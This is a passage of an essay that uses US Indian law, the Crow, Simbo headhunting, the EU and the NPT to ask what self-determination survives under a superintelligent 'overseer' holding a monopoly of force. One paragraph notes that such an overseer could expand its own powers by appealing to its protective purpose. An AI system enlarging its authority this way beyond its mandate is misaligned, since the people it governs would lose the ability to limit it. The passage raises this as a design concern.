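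Marshall's use of "foreign" is close to circular. *The Marshall Trilogy*, a critical commentary on the opinion from Doctrine of Discovery, quotes a law dictionary whose definition of the word comes from this case. By that definition, a country is foreign in the political sense if it lies outside the jurisdiction of the same government. The Cherokees therefore stopped being foreign when the United States claimed jurisdiction over them, whether or not they agreed.

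A year later, the Court heard the appeal of Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall interpreted protection much more generously than before. He wrote that the British Crown had bought Indian land and kept out rival powers' agents but had never interfered in the tribes' internal affairs, and that the Cherokees had accepted American protection on the same terms. He concluded: "Protection does not imply the destruction of the protected." According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court struck down the laws by which Georgia had extended its authority over the Cherokees.

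The Court's position in *Worcester v. Georgia* is the closest it has come to Forethought's nightwatchman. The stronger power guards the frontier and handles outside relations, and the weaker nation governs itself in everything else. But nobody made Georgia obey the ruling, and the state kept Worcester in prison until the following year. In 1838 federal troops rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees and sent them to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

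Half a century later, the federal government was treating its duty to protect the tribes as a reason to govern them. In 1881 a Lakota man named Crow Dog killed the chief Spotted Tail, and the two families settled the matter by Lakota custom, with a payment of money, horses and a blanket. A territorial court still sentenced Crow Dog to hang. The Supreme Court freed him in 1883 because federal law left crimes between Indians to the tribes. Congress responded in 1885 with the Major Crimes Act, which let federal courts try murder and other serious crimes between Indians on tribal land.

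The Court upheld the act in *United States v. Kagama* (1886). As Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025) recounts in *Veneno v. United States*, the Court rejected the government's main argument, that the power to regulate commerce with the tribes covered crimes of this kind. It reasoned instead that the tribes were wards of the nation, that their helplessness gave Congress a duty to protect them, and that this duty gave Congress the power to pass the act.

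*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) removed most of the treaties' remaining force. Under an 1867 treaty, nobody could take more land from the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches unless three-quarters of their adult men signed. Congress opened the land to settlers even though the tribes said that too few had signed and that officials had deceived those who did. The Court held that Congress had "plenary", or complete, authority over tribal affairs, including the power to break treaties, and that judges would not examine its motives.

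Between 1832 and 1903, the Supreme Court turned a limited protectorate into nearly unlimited federal power without any amendment to the Constitution. It reasoned that the duty to protect Native nations implied whatever powers might serve that purpose. An overseer could expand its powers in the same way under a badly drafted code. If it has a general duty to protect people from grave harm, it can use that duty to justify not only stopping torture but also supervising every village court. A list of forbidden acts is safer, provided that the overseer may not add to the list by appealing to its purpose.

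### What the tribes kept

Tribes still have considerable power over their own members and land. In *United States v. Wheeler* (1978), the Court held that a tribe's power to punish its own members is inherent, not granted by Congress. The same year, in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, the Court refused to let a federal lawsuit overturn a membership rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. In *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), it allowed a tribe to tax companies that extracted oil and gas from its reservation. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Tribal Court Litigation 2026* (2026) quotes older case law to say that tribes lack "the full attributes of sovereignty" but may still regulate "their internal and social relations".

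Membership is perhaps the most important of these powers, because it determines who belongs to the people that governs itself. But those it excludes can have a claim too. According to Law360's *Muscogee Chief Says Court Can't Grant Freedmen Citizenship*, descendants of people whom the Muscogee (Creek) Nation once enslaved have gone to federal court to stop the nation from denying them citizenship. Its principal chief replies that only the nation's own constitutional and legislative process can make them citizens. An overseer that banned slavery might face the same argument generations after the last slave was freed, and would have to decide whether the exclusion was a remnant of slavery or an ordinary choice about membership.

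The Court has also found that tribes lost powers that nobody had expressly taken from them. In *Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe* (1978), tribal police had arrested Mark Oliphant, who was not an Indian, on charges of assaulting an officer and resisting arrest at a tribal festival near Seattle. The Court held that tribes could not prosecute non-Indians unless Congress permitted it, because this power was inconsistent with their dependent status. The tribe kept its courts but could not try most of the reservation's residents, since the Court counted about 50 Suquamish and nearly 3,000 non-Indians living there.

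Congress can also restore tribal powers. After the Court ruled in 1990 that tribes could not prosecute members of other tribes, Congress passed a law recognising that they could. The Court upheld that law in *United States v. Lara* (2004). The Spirit Lake Tribe had already convicted Billy Jo Lara, a member of another tribe, of violence against a policeman, and he argued that a federal prosecution would punish him twice for the same act. The Court disagreed because the tribe had acted as a separate sovereign. Over the past fifty years, Congress has tended to widen the tribes' powers while the Court has narrowed them, as Brooklyn Eagle's *In its latest term, Supreme Court reversed almost 200 years of US* (2022) points out.

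The tribes are sovereign enough for a second prosecution to be lawful, but Congress can decide whom they may prosecute. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out this tension in *Lara*, and Gorsuch has since written that the two ideas clash and that only one of them is true. They are compatible if sovereignty means only that a government's authority comes from its own people, but not if it also means that nobody else may take that authority away.

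### Rulings that keep moving the line

In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court held that the Muscogee reservation still existed because Congress had never abolished it. Once courts applied the same reasoning to neighbouring nations, about 43 per cent of Oklahoma, including Tulsa, counted as Indian country. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), a five-to-four majority held that states, as well as the federal government, could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians in Indian country. Gorsuch, who had written the *McGirt* opinion, dissented sharply. The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch Couldn’t Save Tribal Sovereignty From His Conservative Colleagues’ Wrath* repeats the late Justice Antonin Scalia's reported remark at a book signing that the justices were mostly "just making it up" in Indian law.

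In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold the Indian Child Welfare Act, which gives Native families priority in fostering and adopting Native children. Roll Call's *Supreme Court upholds federal law on Native American children* (2023) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett called Congress's power in this field "muscular" and placed it above both tribal and state authority. She also wrote that the Constitution limits this power.

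The Native American Rights Fund (2026) reports that 497 tribes joined a brief in the case and calls the result a significant victory for tribal sovereignty. The tribes had good reason to defend the act, because without it state courts could more easily place their children with strangers. But they were also defending a power that Congress could use against them. SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule* explains that under the plenary power doctrine, Congress could dissolve a tribe "for any reason or no reason at all". Starting in 1953, Congress did end federal recognition of more than a hundred tribes, including the Menominee of Wisconsin, whose status it restored only in 1973.

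In November 2025, the Court declined in *Veneno* to reconsider *Kagama*. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas, called plenary power a theory that "should make this Court blush". He argued that if the Court overturned *Kagama*, tribes could deal with serious crimes among their own people, and those that wanted federal help could agree to it by treaty. A post on the law blog Turtle Talk suggests that the two justices may have different aims, since Thomas has attacked both tribal sovereignty and Congress's power. Tribes would gain little from a weaker Congress if the states took over instead.

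The Court then went a second straight term without deciding an Indian law case on the merits, which had not happened since before 1970, according to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *Memorandum Update of Selected Cases During the October Term 2025* (2026). It let stand a ruling that Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who works for her nation and lives within its reservation, must pay Oklahoma income tax because her home is on privately owned land. In October 2026 it declined to hear a new challenge to the Indian Child Welfare Act, according to the National Indian Law Library's *Indian Law Bulletins* (2026). Pablo's *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases* (2026) describes two more disputes that a federal appeals court took up the next month, one about the status of the Osage Nation's reservation and the other about the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens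 of other tribes.

Whoever has the final say over self-governing nations also decides which groups count as nations. The Chinook Indian Nation, on the Pacific coast, sued for federal recognition, but the lower courts held that recognition is a political question that judges cannot decide. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear its appeal.

An overseer would need this power too. Suppose that a third of the farmers' village declares itself a separate community and the assembly sends the militia to bring the rebels back. If the rebels are still part of the village, the assembly is keeping order at home, but if they are a new community, it is attempting a conquest, which the code forbids. The overseer cannot apply even its simplest rule until it has decided how many communities there are, and people have fought many wars over that question.

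### Self-determination without independence

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Under Article 3, Indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination, which lets them freely decide their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development. Article 4 adds a right to autonomy or self-government in their internal and local affairs, and to the means to fund it. But under Article 46, nothing in the Declaration authorises any action that would break up a sovereign state or impair its political unity.

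Together, these articles describe self-determination without independence. A people may govern its schools, land and courts, but it has no right under the Declaration to secede. This limit was partly a political bargain, since few governments would have voted for a right that their own provinces could use to leave. It is also defensible, because a people can keep its language and live by its own law without an embassy or an army, as long as its neighbours leave it alone.

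The Declaration does not endorse plenary power, however. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that affect them. Congress needed no such consent in *Lone Wolf*. The Declaration is not legally binding, but it sets a higher standard than American law.

Glen Coulthard, a political theorist and member of the Yellowknives Dene in northern Canada, rejects this kind of settlement in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014). He argues that when a state recognises an Indigenous people's rights, it still sets the terms, and the people learn to seek the approval of the power that took their land. He wants Indigenous nations to rebuild their own laws and ways of living from the land without waiting for recognition.

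Coulthard thinks that Canada offers recognition largely to secure its access to land and resources. A well-designed overseer would want neither, so that part of his criticism would not apply to it. His objection that the stronger party sets the terms would still apply. The farmers might enjoy every right on the list and still resent that somebody else decides what those rights are.

Taiaiake Alfred, a Mohawk scholar from Kahnawà:ke near Montreal, goes further in *Peace, Power, Righteousness* (1999). He considers sovereignty itself a European idea that Indigenous peoples should not adopt. In the tradition he defends, no one has absolute authority and no separate body of rulers forces people to obey decisions. A seat at the United Nations would not satisfy this ideal, because it excludes any supreme power, foreign or domestic. Even an overseer that never entered such a community would hold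 the kind of authority over it that the community had chosen to live without.

### The European Union and the right to leave

One might object that no country is fully sovereign any more. France cannot set its own tariffs, because the European Union sets them for all its members. Since 1964, the EU's Court of Justice has held that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. The UN Security Council can impose binding decisions on most of the world. If the French live with all this and still regard themselves as self-governing, the farmers seem to be asking for something that hardly anyone has.

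France's position differs from the tribes'. The European Union has only the powers that France and the other members gave it by treaty, and their ministers and elected representatives help make its laws. The members keep their own armies, and any member may leave under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and, after a bitter dispute but no armed conflict, left in January 2020.

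Even the EU's judges do not have an undisputed final say. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court declared that they had exceeded their powers by approving a European Central Bank programme of bond purchases. The bank gave further reasons for the programme, the German parliament accepted them, and the dispute faded without anyone settling which court was supreme. A union can leave such a question open when it has no means of forcing an answer, but an overseer with a decisive strategic advantage always has the means.

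The right to leave matters most. Each year that a country stays when it could leave, it chooses to accept the rules it dislikes. The Cherokees had no such choice, and under *Cherokee Nation* even a friendship with another power was an offence against the United States. Forethought's overseer cannot let a colony opt out either, because that colony might set off vacuum decay. The objection is right that peoples can share a great deal of authority and remain sovereign, but what makes this possible is the right to leave, which the overseer cannot offer.

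A partial remedy would be to give the communities a share in controlling the overseer. American states cannot secede either, but they send members to Congress, and the Constitution limits what Congress may do to them. The Cherokees' treaty of 1785 promised them a similar role by giving them the right to send a deputy to Congress whenever they thought fit. Congress had still never seated one in 2019, when the Cherokee Nation named a delegate under a later treaty.

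### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference between Congress and the overseer is that Congress answered to voters who wanted the tribes' land. It broke treaties when they became inconvenient, and its agents took Native children from their families and sent them to boarding schools. An overseer that reliably follows a narrow code would do none of this. Most of what Native nations suffered came from what Congress and its agents did, so it is not evidence about the effects of an overseer's mere presence.

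A better comparison is with a hypothetical history in which the United States kept every promise described in *Worcester*, never taking land without free consent or trying a Cherokee for a crime against another Cherokee. The Cherokee Nation would have kept its land in Georgia, its courts and its language. It would have been far better off than it was, but still not independent, because it could not have allied itself with Britain or gone to war, and it would have had to accept the American interpretation of any disputed treaty.

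The overseer would be more generous than this imaginary United States about treaties. It has no reason to forbid ordinary ones between communities, and under Forethought's plan it would even enforce them. But the Cherokees had once had an advantage that no community under an overseer would have, because the overseer would have no rivals. Marshall observed in *Worcester* that rivalry between the English, French and Spanish had given the tribes importance and security, because each empire wanted them as allies. He thought that after the Revolution, when the United States no longer felt so urgent a need for peace, it might well have decided to take "a higher tone".

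The tribes have also been able to persuade the federal government to change its position. They have lobbied Congress, voted in federal elections and argued in federal court, and the act that *Lara* upheld shows that they sometimes win. Business Law Today notes that federal courts now issue more than 650 written opinions a year in cases involving Indian law. An overseer bound to a code would be far more predictable, and a hostile neighbour could not persuade it to take the farmers' fields. But if the farmers thought the code was wrong, they would have to persuade whoever has the power to amend it, because the overseer could not depart from it.

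### Which kinds of self-determination survive

Under a reliable overseer that never intervenes, the farmers could still make and apply their own laws at home. They could choose their judges, tax their harvest and decide who belongs to the village exactly as before. The tribes have done these things under a much less trustworthy superior. If self-determination has the meaning that Articles 3, 4 and 46 of the Declaration together give it, the overseer leaves it intact.

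The farmers would be less able to deal with other peoples as equals. They could still send envoys, sign treaties and keep their promises to their neighbours. But a defensive alliance would not protect them from anything, and if a dispute involved the code, the overseer's answer would matter far more than either side's.

Many peoples also believe that their laws have force because they made them, not because anyone allowed them to. *Wheeler* supports that belief even for nations with a superior, since the Court traced a tribe's power to punish its members to the tribe itself. The farmers could truthfully say the same of their own laws under an overseer. I would still consider the belief weakened, because it would no longer explain why the assembly's decisions are final, only where its authority comes from.

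A superintelligent overseer rules out both full sovereignty and Alfred's ideal of a life without any supreme power. It also rules out a people's right to choose its political status freely, if that right includes choosing to have no superior and later changing its mind. The founders of a colony might vote freely to accept the overseer, as the Irish voted to join the European Community in 1972. Unlike the Irish, though, the colonists' grandchildren could not hold another vote and leave.

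## The Crow and the New Georgia islanders: warrior societies after war was forbidden

An overseer with a monopoly of force would keep every community safe from its neighbours. But some peoples have built much of their lives around fighting their neighbours, and stronger powers forced two of them to stop. The Crow of the northern Great Plains stopped raiding the Sioux and the Blackfeet in the 1880s, after the United States had confined all three peoples to reservations. The people of the New Georgia islands, in the western Solomon Islands, stopped hunting heads around 1900, when British warships and a few officials made it too dangerous. In both cases an outside observer concluded that the people had lost much of what gave their lives purpose.

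### How a Crow warrior earned honour

Plenty Coups (1848–1932) was the last Crow chief to win his rank in the old wars. In old age he told his life story to Frank Linderman, a Montana writer and former trapper, who published it in 1930. His Crow name meant "Many Achievements", according to *Aborigine*, Time's review of the book.

Achievements of this kind, or "coups", were strictly defined. A warrior could count one by striking an enemy with his coup-stick, bow or whip before attacking him in any other way, or by taking a living enemy's weapon. He could also count one by striking the first enemy to fall, touching the enemy's defences under fire, or stealing horses from an enemy camp. Killing an enemy earned him nothing by itself. A warrior who was wounded gained less honour than one who came away unhurt, and had to stain his eagle feather red.

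A warrior could also mark a line by planting his coup-stick in the ground before the enemy, and he then had to hold that spot or die there. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear explains this custom in *Radical Hope* (2006), a book about the Crow. Charles Taylor summarized its argument in The New York Review of Books (2007). The Crow followed the buffalo, so their territory moved with them, and they could keep it only while their rivals accepted that it was theirs. In Lear's view, a coup was the smallest act that could force rivals to accept this.

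War involved all the Crow, not just the men who fought. Lear quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow early in the twentieth century and reported that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploit. Women danced wearing scalps and gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance, a major religious ceremony, was a prayer for revenge.

By about 1883, hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo. The government wanted the Crow to farm, and it treated raiding as a crime, so a young man who brought home Blackfeet horses was now a thief. In 1887 a warrior named Sword Bearer led such a raid, and when he and his friends came back, they fired their guns around the government agency. The government sent the army to arrest them, and Sword Bearer died in the fighting that followed.

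### Why nobody could count a coup

Plenty Coups ended his story with the loss of the buffalo. He told Linderman that when the herds disappeared, his people lost heart and never recovered. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet he lived for almost fifty more years, during which he farmed, led delegations to Washington and became famous.

Lear asks what would have to be true for nothing to have happened, as Plenty Coups said. He sets aside the obvious explanation, that an old man was describing his grief, because it replaces what Plenty Coups said with what outsiders find easy to believe.

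His answer begins with two ways an act can be impossible. If a customer orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo is dead, he can't have the burger, but he did order it. If restaurants have vanished and nobody remembers what ordering was, he can say the same words, but he isn't ordering anything. Crow warriors had always known the first kind of failure, since an enemy might drive a man back from his stick. On the reservation they met the second kind, because touching a man with a stick is a coup only if the two peoples are at war and have a boundary to dispute. Once that contest was over, a Crow who struck a Sioux with a stick was merely hitting him, and could neither succeed nor fail at counting a coup.

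The damage spread because so much else had depended on hunting and war. Taylor asks what it means to be a father if a man cannot pass on the skills of a warrior. He contrasts the Crow with a violinist whose society gives up classical music. She suffers a terrible blow but can still succeed as a parent, a churchgoer or an activist, because those roles never depended on the violin. A Crow warrior had no such alternatives. Lear takes "nothing happened" to mean that the people had lost the concepts they needed to tell a story about themselves.

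If Lear is right, a monopoly of force can do something worse than forbid an act. A forbidden act can keep its meaning, as smuggling does for smugglers, and the ban may even add to its glamour. But an overseer that makes every boundary secure removes the situation in which defending one is an achievement, even if it never punishes anyone.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus admired the book, but argued in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009) that Lear wavers between saying that the old way of life became impossible and saying that it became unintelligible. Dreyfus thought unintelligibility was the deeper problem, because people could then no longer even imagine how the old life had made sense. Lear answered in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he was concerned with practical intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if one treats the question as theoretical.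 For example, an old man might describe a coup perfectly and still be unable to use the idea to decide what to do the next morning.

Lear's reply helps, but even the practical claim seems too strong. Sword Bearer's companions evidently thought they were doing what young Crow men had always done. Joseph Medicine Crow, who grew up on the reservation, served in Germany as an American soldier in the Second World War. He led a war party, knocked down a German soldier and took his rifle, and ran off horses belonging to SS officers. When he came home, he recited these deeds to his relatives. A teaching guide from the Montana Office of Public Instruction says the time for counting coup in the traditional sense had passed, but it also credits him with the four coups that made a man a chief.

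So the Crow had kept the idea of a coup for sixty years with little chance to use it. As Dreyfus's distinction suggests, they had lost only the opportunity, and a foreign war restored it. The United States had ended war between the tribes but kept fighting its own wars, and Crow soldiers have served in many of them. An overseer that watched every settled star would leave no foreign war to join.

### Courage without an enemy

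Lear argues that Plenty Coups drew on an existing Crow tradition to find a new meaning for courage, and that the tribe therefore did not have to despair. Young Crow men went alone into the wilderness to seek dreams, and as a boy Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo would vanish and a storm would knock down every tree but one. That tree was home to the chickadee, a small bird that the Crow admired for listening to others and learning from them. The tribe took the dream as advice to watch the newcomers and find some way to go on, though nobody could yet say what it would be. Lear calls this attitude "radical hope", because people who have it do not yet have the concepts to describe what they hope for.

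The old idea of courage was what philosophers call thick, meaning it came with detailed instructions, such as never retreating from a planted stick. Lear proposes a thinner idea, drawing on Aristotle's account of courage as a mean between cowardice and rashness. A courageous person faces the truth about a frightening situation and acts well without knowing the outcome. By this standard, Plenty Coups was brave to lead his people into farming and urge the young to go to university, because he neither ignored the disaster nor threw lives away fighting it.

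The Crow allied themselves with the Americans against the Sioux. Plenty Coups said they had seen no other way to save their country, and denied that they had acted out of love for the whites or hatred of the Sioux. The Crow kept part of their land, helped by the delegations he took to Washington to lobby for it. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say which leader was right, but Taylor sides with Plenty Coups, whom he considers more realistic.

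Lear makes a stronger case that courage can survive without war than that martial honour can. A nurse, a bankrupt or a farmer in a drought could show thin courage just as well as a warrior, so it is not specific to warriors, or even to the Crow. Lear says that the tribe would need a new Crow poet who could turn its past into new ways of living without nostalgia or imitation. A warrior people under an overseer would face the same task. They might succeed and be admirable, but they still could not win the honour their grandparents had sought.

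### Heads, canoes and births on Simbo

The claim that peace can harm a warrior people has also had statistical support. The British doctor and anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers visited the Solomon Islands in 1908 with his colleague Arthur Hocart. They worked mainly on the small island of Simbo, which Europeans called Eddystone, and also on the larger Vella Lavella.

Rivers (1922), in *The Psychological Factor*, argued that the islanders were dying out largely because they had lost interest in life, and on Simbo he blamed this mainly on the British ban on headhunting. The islanders needed heads to offer to the ghosts of their ancestors when they built a chief's house, launched a canoe or buried a chief. An expedition lasted a few weeks and the fighting often only a few hours, but the preparations took years. Men built new canoes for the voyage, and each stage of the work required rites and feasts,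 for which people planted more gardens and raised more pigs. The ban therefore removed the reason for much of the canoe building, ritual, gardening and pig raising as well.

Rivers supported this with family trees, which the islanders remembered in great detail. He sorted the marriages on Simbo into three generations:

| Generation | Marriages | Children | Children per marriage | Childless marriages |
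|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents | 207 | 447 | 2.2 | 19.4% |
| Parents | 295 | 379 | 1.3 | 46.1% |
| Present (1908) | 110 | 72 | 0.7 | 52.7% |

Rivers acknowledged that some couples in the last group would have more children later. His less reliable sample from Vella Lavella looked even worse, with no family of more than two children in the youngest generation.

Rivers then ruled out the usual explanations. Simbo had no record of severe epidemics and had never had a white missionary. Its people drank little alcohol, and few had left to work on plantations. He concluded that they were choosing not to have children, using abortion and methods they believed prevented conception. He reported that Melanesians asked why they should bring children into the world "only to work for the white man".

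That remark is poor evidence for a theory about headhunting because the complaint is about serving foreigners. People who had never taken a head could reasonably make the same complaint, and nobody would have reason to make it under a fair overseer that demanded no labour.

The dates are a more serious problem. Rivers does not say when each generation married, but if generations are about 25 years apart, most of the parents' marriages took place well before 1900, while the raids were still going on. Childlessness more than doubled in that generation, so the ban cannot explain the increase.

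Later researchers have mostly attributed the decline to disease. In *Population Decline in Island Melanesia* (2020), the geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith argues that sexually transmitted infections, especially gonorrhoea, caused miscarriages, stillbirths and sterility on both islands. He thinks the population probably began to fall before 1850 and fell faster in the 1880s and 1890s. Rivers knew venereal disease was present on Simbo but thought it had done little harm. Gonorrhoea often causes no symptoms in women even when it leaves them sterile, so a visitor could easily have underestimated it.

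Broader evidence supports this. The Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Health* entry suggests that most of the islands lost at least half their people between 1850 and 1950, and describes how outsiders introduced diseases such as tuberculosis and measles. Ulijaszek's *Population Change, Social Reproduction and Local Understandings of Fertility in Melanesia* summarises Bayliss-Smith's finding that Simbo's population recovered only in the mid-twentieth century, largely because better health care reduced deaths. Headhunting had not resumed when the population recovered.

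In *The Ethnographic Experiment* (2014), a collection on the 1908 expedition edited by Edvard Hviding and Cato Berg, Bayliss-Smith and the historian Judith Bennett disagree about Rivers's theory. Bayliss-Smith praises the data but thinks that Rivers's growing interest in neurosis and the unconscious distorted his interpretation. Bennett partly defends Rivers, replying that he recognised several causes, including disease and alcohol, and that despair may have worsened people's health more than a strict separation of mind and body allows. She may be right about sick people who lose heart, but despair would not explain why childlessness rose before the ban.

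Rivers also reported that on some islands where people had adopted Christianity with enthusiasm, the population was growing again after an initial fall. One couple on Nguna, in the New Hebrides, had married about seventy years earlier and now had 23 living descendants. Rivers took the recovery as proof that a new religion could restore the interest in life that the old one had given. If he was right, people needed something to care about, but not necessarily war.

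### Peace among other losses

The islanders and the Crow lost much else at about the same time as they had to give up war, so no record shows what peace alone would have done. The Crow had endured epidemics, and their recognised territory shrank from about 38 million acres in 1851 to about 8 million in 1868, with further cuts later. Officials and missionaries tried to change how the Crow dressed, prayed and brought up their children.

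Plenty Coups dated the end to the loss of the buffalo, not to the ban on fighting. In *When the buffalo went away*, vishalblog quotes a Crow woman who also spoke to Linderman. She had beaten her granddaughter with a saddle-strap for running off to a dance with a bad young man, and then felt ashamed. "I am trying to live a life I do not understand," she said. She was talking about how to raise a child when grandmothers no longer had their old authority, a problem that might have troubled her even if the wars had continued.

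A fairer comparison with the overseer would forbid war and leave everything else in place. Suppose the United States had guaranteed the Crow their hunting grounds, protected the herds, kept settlers out and otherwise intervened only to stop attacks between tribes. The Crow would have remained rich by their own standards, and most of their religion and family life would have survived. Coups would still have lost much of their purpose. On Lear's account, a coup forced a rival to respect the boundary, but rivals would already have respected it because Washington required them to. Peace alone would have damaged the warriors' ideal, but nothing in either history shows that it would have destroyed the people.

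### The villages the raiders emptied

Any account of what the headhunters lost has to include the people they killed. Charles Woodford ran the British administration that suppressed the raids. In *The Solomon Islands*, published in the same collection as Rivers's work, Woodford (1922) said he believed that headhunting and slave raids by New Georgia islanders had been reducing the population of Ysabel, Russell Island and the west end of Guadalcanal for at least three or four centuries. He admitted that he had no census, and he had every reason to think well of his own policy. But Rivers, who condemned the way the British had stopped headhunting, agreed that raiders from Simbo and nearby Roviana had decimated the northern end of Ysabel, though he called this decline purely local.

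The raiders also brought captives home alive and killed them when a later ceremony required a head. No count of the victims exists, so we cannot compare the number of lives saved with the feasts and canoes that disappeared. Still, a custom that requires regularly killing other people has a weak claim to protection, however much it means to those who practise it.

The Crow also gained from peace, since the Sioux, the Cheyenne and the Blackfeet had raided them for decades. They had allied with the Americans because they could not hold their country alone. Living by self-defence suits peoples who usually win, but the villagers of northern Ysabel had every right to defend themselves before the British came, and it had not saved them. When the British stopped the raids, the villagers gave up very little independence and could sleep near the shore.

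### Fighting by agreement

If an overseer forbids only attacks on people who have not consented, a community could still let willing members fight one another. Rivers considered a milder version of this. He thought that officials who understood the islanders' religion could have persuaded them to offer their ancestors pigs' heads instead of human ones, as other peoples had replaced human sacrifices with animals. Canoe races at the ceremonies could have given men a reason to keep building canoes. He insisted that such a change had to grow out of the islanders' own institutions and have their consent.

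Nobody tried his plan on Simbo, but something similar happened in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. A missionary introduced cricket there in the early 1900s, partly to replace fighting between villages. The islanders rewrote the rules, put whole villages on each side, and added war magic and dances. Their version of the game has lasted for more than a century.

A warrior people under an overseer might want a more dangerous substitute for war than cricket. Adults could agree to duels or pitched battles with real weapons, and a narrow code might well allow them. Such fights would demand skill and nerve, and the whole community could watch and remember who stood firm. This would preserve much of what young men want from war, perhaps enough for many of them.

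An agreed fight would not reproduce what a warrior did when he planted a coup-stick. He was protecting the camp behind him from people who would take his family's hunting grounds if he failed. The fighters in an agreed fight would be in real danger, but each would have promised to stop when the rules required it, and their families would be safe whoever won. A community could raise the stakes by giving the winners the best land for a year, but everyone would know that they had created this risk themselves and could vote to end it.

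Two communities might go further and agree by treaty to fight each other. Unlike a duel at home, such a war could win respect from outsiders, as a coup had to. But somebody would have to consent on behalf of the children and the people who wanted no part in it. If the treaty exempted them and their homes, the war would again become a dangerous game. Otherwise, the overseer would have good reason to treat the war as an attack on them.

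### Honour and the defence of one's own

A Crow won honour by taking Blackfeet horses, and a Simbo man won it by taking a head. Both required attacks that the code forbids, so an overseer would end them through its rules rather than its mere presence, and protecting the raided peoples is a good reason to do so. The harder case is a community that never attacks anyone but reserves its highest honour for people who defend it against an invader. It breaks no rule, but no invader will ever come. If its members can win honour only against a real enemy, the overseer's presence alone makes that impossible.

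Courage would be in much less danger. People would still have to fight fires, explore strange planets and tell their neighbours unwelcome truths. A tradition that could honour these deeds as it once honoured coups would be weakened but would survive. The headhunters' descendants have done something similar. In *The Ethnographic Experiment*, the anthropologist Christine Dureau reports that Solomon Islanders, now Christians, call their ancestors "good sinners", which lets them respect the men without wanting the raids back.

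Most people who talk about defending their own have a plainer ideal. They want their families and land to be safe, and they want to be the ones who protect them. A reliable overseer would protect their families and land better than any militia could, which would leave them little to defend against. The farmers' militia could still help in a flood or restrain a violent neighbour, but it would never have an invader to repel.

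People who want to defend their own usually care more that their people are safe than that they do the defending themselves. Few parents would want raiders to return so that they could stand guard against them, and Plenty Coups accepted a stronger ally because he cared more about keeping the country than about who defended it. A superintelligent overseer would therefore weaken the ideal of defending one's own without ruling it out. It would rule out the ideal of a people who believe they must owe their safety to nobody else, which is close to the right of self-defence that belongs to full sovereignty, because they would live under its protection however strong their own defences were.

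## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and communities barred from the strongest technology

A people that refuses to depend on anyone else for its safety might want to build a machine as strong as the overseer, but the code bars rivals. This ban would also affect many people who have no interest in fighting, including communities that take pride in making whatever they use and others that hope to create minds greater than any now alive, or to become such minds themselves.

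A ban of this kind has applied to governments since 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force. The treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others have promised under it never to make them.

### Five countries and everybody else

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country that joins must do so as a state without nuclear weapons, however powerful or peaceful it is, and any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states.

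In Article II, the countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, accept them or seek help in making them. Article III requires these countries to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, so that they can't secretly turn reactor fuel into bombs. The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept these inspections.

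In return, the others keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, and members with advanced technology agree to share it. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the Security Council what those events are.

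The five still have their weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and that the United States and Russia held 90 per cent of them. The total is less than a quarter of what it was in the mid-1980s, so the promise in Article VI has been partly kept. But the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026.

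### India, South Africa and North Korea

India never signed the treaty. China had attacked it in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and India sought a security guarantee from other powers but didn't get one. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India, and pointed out that the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for protection while telling India to do without them.

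The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Singh thought this made the division between haves and have-nots permanent, and he called the result "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He would accept only disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

Singh's complaint about inequality is hard to answer, since a cut-off date rewards whoever armed first, but it is a weaker defence of the tests. Pakistan held its own tests within weeks, and a critic in the magazine Himal Southasian argued that India had been safer before May 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. Pride also played a part. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* describes a widespread public thirst for international recognition and says that Indians saw nuclear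 capability as part of what made their nation unique.

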